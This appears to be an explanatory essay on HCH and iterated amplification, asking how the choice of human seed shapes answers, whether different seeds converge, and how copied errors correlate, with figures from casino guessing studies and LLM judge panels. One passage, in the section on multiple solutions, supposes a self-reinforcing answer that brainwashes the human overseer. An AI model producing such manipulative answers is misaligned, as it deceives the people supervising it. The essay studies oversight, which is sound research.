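# Choosing which humans seed HCH and iterated amplification

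## What do HCH and iterated amplification copy from a person?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised process in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, and every copy can consult further copies. Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model to approximate HCH. Both are part of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too large or complicated for anyone to check directly.

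A model learns from a training signal, a measure of its success, which is hard to produce for some complex tasks. A short program can check whether a list of numbers is in order, and a person can label a photograph. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives two harder examples, the design of a transit system and the security of a large computer network, which nobody can look over and simply mark right or wrong. Iterated amplification assumes that a person can split a big task like these into clearly smaller parts and can do the smallest parts themselves.

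Everything in the finished system traces back to somebody's judgment. In the technical papers, H stands for this person. Here, "the seed" means the person or people whose judgment the process copies throughout. Researchers have argued at length about whether the process could work, but have written much less about who the seed should be.

### One question, down the tree and back up

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *Humans Consulting HCH* in January 2016 and reposted it in November 2018 (paulfchristiano, 2018). It imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty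 of problems. Beth Barnes put it more simply on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that one model of a good answer is what a human would say after thinking for longer and with more resources.

Since a copy can ask several questions, the copies form a branching structure, the tree. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches how a person might break up the task of comparing two designs for a public transit system, and the sketch illustrates how a tree would handle it. The Hugh at the top receives the question "Which design is better?" and cannot answer it in one sitting. He asks three smaller questions, each for a fresh Hugh: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The Hugh with the usefulness question splits it again, asking which groups of riders each design serves well or badly,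 how many people it can carry, and how often it will be out of service. Suppose the Hugh who gets the last of these can settle it from the records of similar systems. His answer is a leaf judgment, which is an answer a copy gives directly, without handing any part of the question to another copy.

The copies then pass their answers back up. The Hugh who asked about usefulness learns, say, that the first design reaches more of the outlying districts, that the second carries more people at rush hour, and that the first breaks down less. He combines these into one answer and sends up "the first, narrowly". The Hugh at the top weighs this alongside a cost estimate and a list of risks, then replies, without any single copy having worked through the whole problem.

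In the comments under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then a perfect copy of Hugh must do the same, and so must the copy's copy. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail this way: if Hugh passes questions on unchanged, the result is an infinite chain of copies that never does any work. But Hugh can follow a better rule, answering what he can and splitting up questions that are too complicated. That rule has to come from Hugh, because the definition of HCH does not supply it. Christiano accepted that when chains of questions never end, specifying the human is not enough to determine what HCH would answer.

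HCH is more a family of processes than a single one. Rafael Harth made this explicit in another comment by writing HCH with two subscripts, h for the human and t for the time each copy has to think. A different h gives a different HCH, which may give different answers. The time can be short. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the non-profit Ought, assumes a person who has 15 minutes per task. Harth was unsure whether any human could make HCH's answers superintelligent with an hour per copy.

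Another commenter asked how far a tree of ten levels could get if each copy had a day to think and could ask ten questions. Christiano's reply began "Depends on the human", and he guessed that the tree could do something like get from no calculus to general relativity, which he admitted was more than most people would expect. If every copy asks all ten questions, the tree contains about 1.1 billion copies of Hugh. Nine-tenths of them are on the bottom level and can't ask anyone else, so most of the working days in the tree go into judgments made at that level.

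### Replacing the copies with a model

Nobody can assemble a billion copies of Hugh, so iterated amplification uses a model in their place. In the amplification step, the person answers harder questions than they could alone by giving parts of each question to many copies of the current model. In the distillation step, the developers then train the model to produce the answers that the person and the copies reached together, but quickly and without the person. The person gets the improved model as an assistant, and the cycle repeats.

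At first the model answers at random and is no help, so the person answers what they can unaided, and the model learns to copy these simple answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for the model, and the model learns to copy those answers too. According to Christiano and colleagues, the person with the model's help is modestly smarter than the model alone at each stage, so the answers the model is trained to copy keep improving as the model does.

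If the person calls on two copies of the model in each round, the model imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 humans after n rounds, according to a commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme. That is 1,023 humans after ten rounds and over a million after twenty. Another commenter pointed out that the human stays the same in every round. The assistants improve, but no step in the scheme replaces the human with someone wiser.

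Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training the model to imitate a person using the model leads to HCH in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time. Christiano also described a variant in which the model is trained to maximise the person's evaluation of its answers, so the seed human scores answers instead of being imitated.

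Christiano and colleagues record transcripts of a person answering questions. Each transcript holds a question, the subquestions the person asked, the answers that came back and the person's final answer. To save the person's time, they use these transcripts to train a second model to predict the person's subquestions and final answers, and this model then generates most of the training data. A seed's reasons, doubts and background knowledge reach the system only so far as they show up in those subquestions and answers.

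In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, on five toy tasks such as finding the shortest path between two points in a graph. For one task, applying a permutation many times, the algorithm's "judgment" amounted to the rule that applying it 2k times means applying it k times and then k times again. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm, where ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. These results are decent evidence that the training loop is stable and can work with relatively few such calls. They don't help with choosing a seed, because a correct rule for splitting a permutation contains no human values or blind spots for the model to copy. The researchers said the experiments did not address whether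 humans can decompose interesting real tasks, and OpenAI said it left people out because they would introduce complications.

Those complications remain largely unexplored. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, list iterated amplification in *Human-AI Complementarity* among the techniques "not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". The closest recent experiment is in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), who tested what they call iterative subtask delegation with paid human raters on 3,957 safety-related questions. Their method doesn't use distillation, and it reverses the roles. The model splits the task, answers the parts it is confident about, and leaves the rest to the human.

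Committees of three raters got 64.5% right with this help and 62.5% without. But on the questions that the model (Gemini) got wrong by itself, they got 21.8% right with help and 36.2% without. On one dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. Still, the results suggest that a scheme can keep a human in the loop but take rather little from that human if the model chooses the questions and drafts the replies.

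### Four places where the seed's judgment enters

In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, read together with Vaniver's rule, the human shapes the result by choosing which subquestions to ask, what to say at a leaf, how to combine the answers that come back, and when to stop splitting. Christiano and colleagues do not list these four choices themselves.

Choosing subquestions is partly a technical skill, but it also depends on which people Hugh thinks of. One item in the transit sketch, for example, is to identify groups of users whom a design may serve well or poorly. Every question in the tree comes from a copy of Hugh, so if night-shift workers never occur to him, no copy will ask about the last bus.

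Some leaf judgments are factual, such as OpenAI's example of deciding whether a particular line in a log file is suspicious. Training and experience improve this kind of judgment. Other leaf judgments are not factual. The lowest items in the transit sketch include estimating interest rates, but also "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences", which means deciding how much less a benefit counts because it comes later. A copy who reaches that question can't look up the answer, and can only consult their own view or their guess at other people's.

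Most of the person's influence comes from how they combine subanswers. In other systems that learn by improving on themselves, such as the ones that mastered Go, the rules of the game determine who won. Iterated amplification has no such outside standard. According to Christiano and colleagues, what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how the human combines the subanswers, which "usually involves both facts and value judgments". When Hugh decided that reaching the outlying districts and breaking down less outweighed capacity at rush hour, he was defining "useful" for everything above him in the tree.

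The easiest habit to overlook is how soon a person stops splitting questions. A seed who is quick to feel sure will answer near the top of the tree, so the result is close to one person's snap opinion. A hesitant seed keeps splitting until time or levels run out. Designers can make part of this decision themselves, as they did in 2018 by fixing in advance how many subquestions each question would get. Their hand-written algorithm also returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. A human seed would need the habit of admitting that the subanswers don't settle the question, and people vary in how readily they do this.

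### Competence and values

The seed passes on both competence and values through these four openings. Competence means skill in breaking problems down, the knowledge to answer questions at the leaves, and a sense of when an answer is good enough. Values are a view of what makes one outcome better than another.

Hubinger discusses them under separate headings, and their requirements differ. For the system to be capable, the sort of person who would supply the training data must be able to break down tasks they cannot solve whole. The guest post on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives a similar condition, that someone above a certain threshold of general ability could eventually solve anything, given enough time, memory and assistants of similar intelligence, and that at least some human experts are above this threshold. Nobody has shown that such a threshold exists. If it does,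 a seed chosen for competence only has to be above it, and two people who are both above it differ more in how long they take than in what they can eventually solve. Whoever the seed is, on Christiano's definitions a system of this kind is never more capable than the predictor or learner underneath it.

There is no such threshold for values. Hubinger thinks that whether HCH is aligned probably depends "heavily on the specific humans used" and on the policy they follow. If two equally able people disagree about how to weigh rush-hour capacity against service to outlying districts, the versions of HCH based on them will recommend different transit systems, unless long deliberation would bring them to the same view.

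Choosing a seed is difficult because a person's transcripts reflect both their competence and their values. "The first, narrowly" might rest on a good estimate of breakdowns or on a fondness for the suburbs, and a model trained on the answer picks up both. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength of the method, because the model can learn the goal while it learns the skill and nobody has to write the goal down. But it also means that one cannot easily take the engineering skill from one person and the priorities from another, at least while there is a single seed.

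Christiano's best case is a system as capable as its underlying machinery and aligned with the human's enlightened judgment, but he adds in parentheses that this holds at least when the human seeding it is "suitably prudent and wise". He wrote that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. A Hugh who refuses to rely on any subanswer he cannot check himself is hard to mislead, but he will not get far beyond what he could have done alone. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could have both safety and capability, and he did not say how to recognise a suitably wise person beforehand.

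## Would different people reach the same answers after enough deliberation?

If every reasonable person's HCH tree reached the same answers, nobody would need to identify a suitably wise person beforehand. There is an argument that the trees would agree. Suppose Alice has knowledge and ways of thinking that Hugh lacks. Hugh can still read, follow an argument and admit a mistake, and HCH gives him as many copies of himself as he likes. Some copies can study Alice's field, others can work out what she would say and why, and others can judge whether she is right. Alice's copies can do the same for Hugh. After enough work, both trees would have considered the same arguments, so it would no longer matter which person was the seed.

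This argument is a reconstruction, mostly from what Christiano has written about how capable a weak reasoner can become with the help of copies. It assumes that a competent person's tree can acquire anyone else's knowledge and skill, and that people who have heard all the same arguments will agree.

### How far a seed can climb

*Capability amplification*, which Christiano first posted in October 2016, sets out the basic concepts. It defines a policy as a rule that gives an output for every input, so a person answering questions counts as one. Suppose a system A can't tell whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person can ask A how to measure solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams of salt, 2 kilograms of sugar), and conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and A together form the amplified policy, A⁺.

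A policy C is reachable from A if amplifying A gives a result at least as good as C, or if A can reach some intermediate policy that can reach C. Each intermediate policy must be one that developers can run efficiently, such as a ten-layer neural network. An obstruction divides the policies into a low group and a high group, such that amplifying a low policy never gives a result as good as any high one. A policy that starts in the low group therefore stays there, however many rounds of amplification follow. Sometimes a threshold on some measure separates the groups, and amplification can raise a low policy's score up to that threshold but never past it.

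Christiano argues that, under some simple assumptions, repeatedly amplifying a policy that outputs nothing leads to a fixed point, a policy that further amplification leaves unchanged. He calls it Ω and describes it as very similar to HCH. Ω is built entirely from the human's own behaviour, including their use of whatever tools they have. For the choice of human to make no difference, one person's Ω would have to match another's.

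One of Christiano's examples suggests how people's answers could differ. In it, a person's brain holds a random function. The person hears a string of ones and zeros, one digit per second, and responds with a one or a zero. The only way to learn the response is to ask. If the whole procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can ask about a string longer than N digits, and extra copies of the person don't help because they all face the same limit. Missing those responses doesn't matter if the function is noise. But if it contains knowledge about how to act effectively, a policy without that knowledge may lose out to a rival that has it. Real expertise could be lost in a similar way. If Alice needs a whole day with a problem before she can draw on her experience, a tree of Alices with 15 minutes each will never use it.

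Christiano is less worried about missing knowledge of values. He thinks an AI system could manage at first by knowing only that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control of the systems they build, and don't want those systems to fall behind competitors. It could learn the rest later. This supports the idea that differences between people wash out, since Hugh and Alice probably agree on all of this even if they disagree about buses. Christiano concedes that a system might lack a nuanced understanding of what people consider terrible, and would then have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things in the short term.

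Paul Christiano guessed that ten levels of copies with a day each could get from no calculus to general relativity if the copies can send each other pointers. Pointers are references to other copies or to stored work, so a message that includes them can convey more than one copy could write out. The commenter cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like, but nobody in the thread answered.

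Christiano raises the same difficulty in *Capability amplification*. He imagines copies who have never encountered calculus, last a day each, and have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. It's possible that no copy would ever understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write correct sentences about it. Christiano called this a hard problem. One commenter was "pretty optimistic" that a single human thinking for a long time could reach superhuman performance by current standards, but noted that amplification has to get there in a particular structured way, which is a stronger claim and the one the washing-out argument needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was more pessimistic, and could see no consistent way to fill in the details that would make Christiano's whole scheme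 work.

In debate, a related scheme, two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, suggests that there is a threshold that determines whether debate makes a judge better or worse, though they say this is only an intuition. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater exposes the bias could end up with unbiased debates. A judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would reward debaters for feeding it, and would end up worse than before. If HCH has a similar threshold, adding copies would bring the answers of people above it closer together, but would push apart the answers of someone just above it and someone just below.

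### Could Hugh's tree know everything that Alice's knows?

Christiano tried to define a reasoner that no computation of roughly its own size can outthink in *Towards formalizing universality*, a post from January 2019. It compares two sets of expectations, E₁ and E₂, from the point of view of an evaluator whose own expectations are E. The first set dominates the second if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets,

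E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Suppose Hugh's tree estimates that a tram line will cost £10 million and Alice's tree estimates £20 million. If Hugh's tree dominates, an evaluator who hears both figures still expects £10 million, because she believes Hugh's tree has already accounted for anything useful in Alice's.

A family of reasoners is "ascription universal" if it can dominate every computation in this way, given a slightly larger budget than the computation has. In the comments, Christiano said he was aiming for a constant multiple, meaning that a version of HCH with budget kn would dominate the same version with budget n, for some fixed k above 1. He compared this to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any other such machine's program with only a modest slowdown.

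Applied to two people, universality would make the washing-out argument more precise. If k were 3, a tree with three million copies of either Hugh or Alice would dominate a tree with one million copies of the other, so choosing the wrong seed would be no worse than having a third as many copies.

Christiano doubted that any of his idealised candidates would be universal with an unrestricted human inside, because people are likely to behave badly when given arbitrarily complex inputs. Designers could show the human only small inputs, but the human could then not use any knowledge or skills that depend on seeing large ones.

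The definition also depends on the evaluator, because a universal reasoner has to know every fact the evaluator knows. So from Paul's perspective, a debate he judges may be universal, but one Alice judges can't be unless he believes she knows everything he knows. Christiano considers this an artifact of the definition and hopes for a better one. Under the current definition, if Hugh and Alice each know something the other doesn't, each has grounds to say the other's tree is missing something.

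Some kinds of reasoning look easier to match than others. If a program reasons from axioms, the copies can follow its deductions, check whether the axioms explain the data, and come to trust the conclusions. Christiano is also tentatively optimistic about reasoners that design other reasoners, since understanding the designer helps a lot in understanding the design. He worries much more about opaque methods that work even though no one can give an argument for why.

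### Talent that its owner cannot explain

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (Alex Zhu, 2019) takes up this worry with a human example. Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician, compiled nearly 3,900 results in his short life, and other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them correct. In one well-known story, a friend gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of puzzles. He said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to mind.

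Zhu accepts that explicit, verbal reasoning can check Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have done it. He doubts that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind them, and as far as he knows, nobody since has reasoned in the same style. If he is right, a tree of ordinary mathematicians could verify the results of a tree of Ramanujans but could not discover them on its own.

A later commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought Ramanujan's flashes of insight were exaggerated. The house puzzle requires x² = n(n + 1)/2, where n = 288 is the number of houses and x = 204. This rearranges to (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1, a case of Pell's equation, which is usually solved with continued fractions. The commenter said an experienced mathematician could plausibly see the connection within a minute, and that continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work. The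 commenter also cited the mathematician Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. According to Berndt, Ramanujan had already recorded in a notebook that 1729 is the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two different ways, so his famous remark about it was not a sudden insight.

The commenter admitted to not having read much about Ramanujan, but the algebra is easy to check and makes the story less mysterious. The commenter thinks such quick recognition comes from hundreds or thousands of hours in one area, and concludes that anyone who can imitate modern Fields medallists can imitate Ramanujan. This does little to show that Hugh could, because it leaves open whether a tree of people who are nothing like Fields medallists could do the same.

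In principle, Hugh only needs to be able to check a proof. His copies could write out every possible proof up to some length and keep the ones that work, so with unlimited copies his tree could prove any theorem that Ramanujan's could. Talent matters when copies are limited, because it reduces the number of candidates to check. If a proof takes ten steps and each step has a hundred plausible options, there are 10²⁰ candidates. The ten-level tree has about a billion copies on its bottom level, so if each of them checked one candidate, Hugh would need a hundred billion such trees.

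Another commenter on Zhu's post suggested that HCH might work out how the talented reasoner thinks and then think the same way. That could require new theory, and the budget for it might grow faster than any fixed multiple of the reasoner's own, or even faster than any polynomial. Then there would be no constant k, and a better seed could help more than any budget the designers could provide.

### Knowing what someone values and sharing it

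Now suppose Hugh's tree does learn everything Alice thinks about public transport, including why she would put rush-hour capacity ahead of the outlying districts. Hugh could then predict her answer to any question and still disagree with it, so the washing-out argument works only if reflection also brings people's values together.

Irving and Askell expect some disagreement to remain about which actions are good or bad, both between individuals and between cultures, even if people had their biases pointed out to them, had all the knowledge in the world, and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell haven't tested this expectation.

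The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that rational, informed people would converge on the same moral views. As *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* recounts, he thought that moral debate has historically tended to end in agreement, and that this is good evidence for his view. The paper replies that convergence can have causes that don't involve people discovering any objective moral truth.

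Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe several such causes in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). One is pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890, its president reported a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Another cause is that goods such as health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree that they are worth having without agreeing on what to use them for. Copies of Hugh have no neighbours or governments pressuring them, so agreement from the first cause might never form in his tree. Agreement from the second might disappear as his copies work out what they want health and wealth for.

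Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same place and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction puts them far apart. HCH is meant to take reflection much further than people have so far, so small differences between them could lead to very different answers. The analogy fails if reflection tends to pull people towards some common point.

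Deliberation might bring people closer to agreement, because much moral disagreement could stem from factual disagreement or from errors in reasoning that people would recognise once someone pointed them out. A large tree should be good at resolving both. Forethought accepts this but doubts that it would be enough, because ethics has many "free parameters", choices that neither facts nor logic settle. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, who want to produce as much happiness as possible, they would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it, and what kinds of brain produce it most efficiently. They could also reflect differently, one trusting strong intuitions and the other preferring simple principles.

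Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement in belief is more likely if there are objective moral truths, but people may not want to act on truths that strike them as weird or alien. Hugh could follow an argument to its conclusion and still leave that conclusion out of his answer. If there are no such truths, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect people with different starting points to end up with exactly the same views. We can still ask whether people would converge without first deciding whether objective moral truths exist, because, as *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* notes, people on both sides of that dispute could agree on a prediction about what humans would come to believe.

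The argument in *Convergence and Compromise* is persuasive on whether people would agree closely enough to produce a nearly ideal future, but a system choosing between two transit designs needs much less agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two moral views whose lists of improvements both begin with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, and differ only further down. For questions near the top of such lists, Hugh and Alice may be interchangeable. The choice between them would matter more as the system gained enough power to make the improvements further down.

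Even one person may not have a single set of values for reflection to uncover. Forethought, citing Joe Carlsmith, suspects that many people would regard their idealised self as undesirably alien. Suppose Hugh's tree, after the equivalent of millions of years of thought, tells him to give up something he cares about deeply, for reasons he can't follow. His copies may have seen something he missed, or they may have drifted into values that aren't his. If his true values are whatever ideal reflection would produce, he has no independent answer to check theirs against, and whether they are right depends on which way of reflecting counts as ideal.

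Hugh could choose a way of reflecting now, but he would be choosing it with the same confusions that reflection is supposed to clear up. Leaving the choice to his more reflective self wouldn't narrow down the outcomes much, because a Hugh whose copies have argued him out of caring about strangers, for example, will probably approve of the arguments that persuaded him. The order in which he meets the arguments may also matter. Some outcomes are still less plausible than others, since hardly any version of Hugh would endorse things such as cruelty for its own sake, but different versions could disagree about a good deal.

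HCH's designers in effect choose a way of reflecting when they decide how long each copy gets, how many questions it may ask and what it may read. Irving and Askell, citing Sugden, warn against picturing a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone human shell, and think it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. If they are right, the answers from a tree of Hughs with 15 minutes each could differ from those of a tree of Hughs with a day each by as much as either differs from the answers of Alice's tree.

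### When one person's tree has several solutions

HCH can also fail to determine a single answer, even if Hugh's values are perfectly settled. By definition, the machine's answer to a question must match what Hugh would say after consulting the machine. Suppose Hugh estimates 60 and then averages his estimate with the machine's answer, x. Then x must equal (60 + x)/2, so x can only be 60. If he instead repeats whatever the machine tells him, the condition is x = x, which any answer satisfies. If the question is yes-or-no and he always contradicts the machine, no answer meets the definition.

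The commenter cousin_it raised more sinister possibilities. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human who reads it into returning the same answer. Every copy would then pass it on, which would still satisfy HCH's definition. Or the copies might all be convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Replying to these examples, Christiano conceded that endless chains of questions leave HCH's answers undetermined. He wrote that if one of the possible solutions is bad, someone has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

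A sensible seed can avoid many of the loops. Vaniver suggested that copies could pass down a record of the questions so far, so that a copy who finds that A depends on B, B on C and C on A can notice the circle. Kennaway suggested a stricter rule, that Hugh should only ask questions smaller than his own, in some ordering where every chain of smaller questions ends. Designers can also cap the number of levels, which guarantees that the chain stops. But if each Hugh repeats his copy's answer, the final answer will be whatever the Hugh at the bottom guessed.

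Arithmetic problems and estimates of a tram line's cost are easy to break into smaller questions, but it can be hard to say what the smaller questions would be when the question is about values. If Hugh is asked what matters most in life, he might reasonably ask a copy of himself what he would think after reflecting for longer, and that copy might reasonably ask another copy the same thing.

### Where agreement is plausible

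Convergence is most plausible in mathematics. If Hugh and Alice can both check proofs reliably, their trees shouldn't contradict each other about which theorems are true. But one tree may prove far more theorems than the other, which is a reason to choose the better mathematician.

Some theory suggests that people would agree on empirical questions. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* presents a framework, meant to cover iterated amplification among other schemes, in which agents exchange messages and update their beliefs until their expectations about a set of objectives are close enough with high probability. Robert Aumann's standard result on agreement requires agents to start with the same prior beliefs, but this framework doesn't. However, separate trees of Hughs and Alices don't exchange messages, so they would need access to the same evidence.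 Deliberation also can't replace an experiment that neither tree can run, and two trees can agree on something false.

Answers to moral questions vary more between people. Hugh and Alice will probably both condemn a design that is likely to kill passengers. They are much less likely to settle on the same trade-off between rush-hour capacity and service to outlying districts, because that is one of the free parameters. Irving and Askell suggest that a system which recognises that an answer depends on something people disagree about can look for an action that is reasonable either way, or wait while people deliberate further. But a tree seeded only by Hugh contains no actual disagreement between people, so he would have to realise for himself that someone like Alice would object.

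Some questions about personal preferences are factual questions about somebody else, so different people could reach the same answer. Irving and Askell use the example of an assistant that helps a person choose between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali. One argument for Bali is that this person would rather be too hot than too cold. Hugh and Alice could both accept that argument and recommend Bali, even if Hugh can't stand the heat. If each of them instead answered with the place they would like to go themselves, more deliberation wouldn't bring their answers any closer.

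## What happens to a person's errors when the person is copied?

Many of the questions in Hugh's tree have right answers, and he will get some of them wrong. Suppose he estimates the cost of a tram line on several different days, without remembering his earlier answers. He says £9 million one day and £11 million another, because a different example comes to mind. This is random error, which varies from one occasion or copy to the next. Every time, he also leaves out the cost of moving the water pipes under the street, because he doesn't know they need moving. This is systematic error, a mistake that a person reliably makes on some kind of question. If a hundred copies of Hugh estimate the cost and the copy above them takes the average, the high and low guesses largely cancel out, but the average still leaves out the cost of moving the pipes.

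### Averaging one person's guesses

Between 2013 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain ran three competitions in which visitors guessed how many small objects were in a transparent container. Many people entered more than once, so *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) could compare the average of one person's guesses with the average of different people's, using nearly 1.2 million entries.

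The error in each guess has three parts: an error common to the whole crowd, the person's own bias, and noise. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging across people also removes their individual biases. In the study, the variance of those biases, τ², was about twice the variance of the noise, σ². Averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person is therefore as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1 + σ²/τ² people, or about 1.5 people.

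Neither method removes the error the whole crowd shares. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips, and the geometric mean of all 407,622 entries was 41,278, 86% too high.

Copies may do somewhat better than a real person guessing twice, because they don't remember each other's answers. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when the player entered them at the same time, and about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. The players chose when to guess, so the delay may not explain all of the difference. But if Hugh's copies all start in exactly the same state and read the same words, they may all give the same answer, and averaging them wouldn't help. Designers would have to introduce some variety, for example by rewording the question.

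Pooling copies' answers may help least when the seed is skilled. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen on a screen. Twelve practice rounds with feedback made them much more accurate, but averaging each person's own answers no longer helped, because each person gave almost the same answer every time.

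### How many independent judges are the copies worth?

Suppose each of n copies makes a judgment whose error has variance s², and the errors of any two copies have correlation r. If r is 0, one copy's error tells us nothing about another's, and if r is 1, the errors are identical. The variance of the average combines n variances of s² with n(n − 1) covariances of rs², all divided by n²:

variance of the mean = s²[n + n(n − 1)r]/n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

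More copies shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first, rs², untouched. For n independent judges, the variance would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges who would do as well as the n correlated ones:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.3, a hundred judges count as about 3.3 independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so a million judges also count as about 3.3.

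| Number of copies | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The idea is old in the study of expert opinion. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. The casino result follows the same formula. The errors in one person's guesses, measured against the crowd's average, have a correlation r of about two-thirds, so 1/r is again about one and a half.

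Researchers have recently applied the formula to panels of language models, which is relevant because iterated amplification replaces the copies of Hugh with a model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

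Kohli also tried established methods of weighting and combining the votes, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. This is one result on one task, but it is a reason not to assume that longer deliberation makes errors more independent. Adding judges doesn't help much either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models counted as only about two votes on similar tasks, using this way of measuring errors.

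The closest thing to copies in this research is a pair of models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their errors were more correlated than those of different models (0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24), but far from identical. If every pair of judges in a panel had errors this correlated, the panel would count as no more than about 2.8 independent judges, however large it was.

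The effective number can also make a panel look better than it is. Variance measures how far errors spread around their average, so if every copy underestimates every cost by £2 million, neither the variance nor r will reflect it. Li and colleagues therefore count the squared average error separately when calculating a panel's total error.

### A seed with a blind spot

Suppose Hugh answers yes-or-no questions of many types. He is always wrong on 10% of the types and right 80% of the time on the rest, where his mistakes are random. One copy of him is right on 72% of questions overall. If eleven copies vote on a question of a type Hugh can handle, the majority is right 98.8% of the time, and with 101 copies it is wrong less than once in a billion. On the types he can't handle, all the copies agree on the wrong answer, so voting can raise his overall accuracy to at most 90%.

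Suppose a problem needs ten answers of ten different types, and all of them have to be right. Hugh succeeds with probability 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%, if he sends each question to one copy, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if he sends each one to a large crowd of copies. Even with more copies, he would still fail about two times in three. A large crowd copied from a seed who is reliably wrong on only 5% of types would succeed about 60% of the time.

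In this example, the correlation between two copies' errors is 2/7, or about 0.29, so a correlation near 0.3 doesn't require an especially foolish seed. The effective number of 3.4 for a hundred copies is an average across types. The copies are as good as a hundred independent judges on the types Hugh can handle, but no better than one judge on the others.

The 35% figure applies only if Hugh's blind spots are scattered at random and he needs every answer to be right. If the blind spots cluster, so that a problem tends to contain either ten questions he can handle or ten he can't, his chance of success could be as high as 90%. If a problem has several routes to the solution, a wrong answer on one of them need not prevent success, and designers could build a tree to look for such routes.

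### An oracle that is wrong in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute takes up that idea in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He models the human as an oracle H, a source of answers that the rest of the system can consult but can't look inside. H's answers are somewhat random, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. A machine M works through a tree of questions and consults H at the leaves. The whole tree would be too large to run, so two AI debaters argue about the answer and only part of the tree has to run.

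For this to work, M has to be safe with a real, fallible human as H. M can deal with random error by querying H enough times. If H is systematically wrong about something, M has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement, so he looks for a debate that would be safe under the more specific assumption that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

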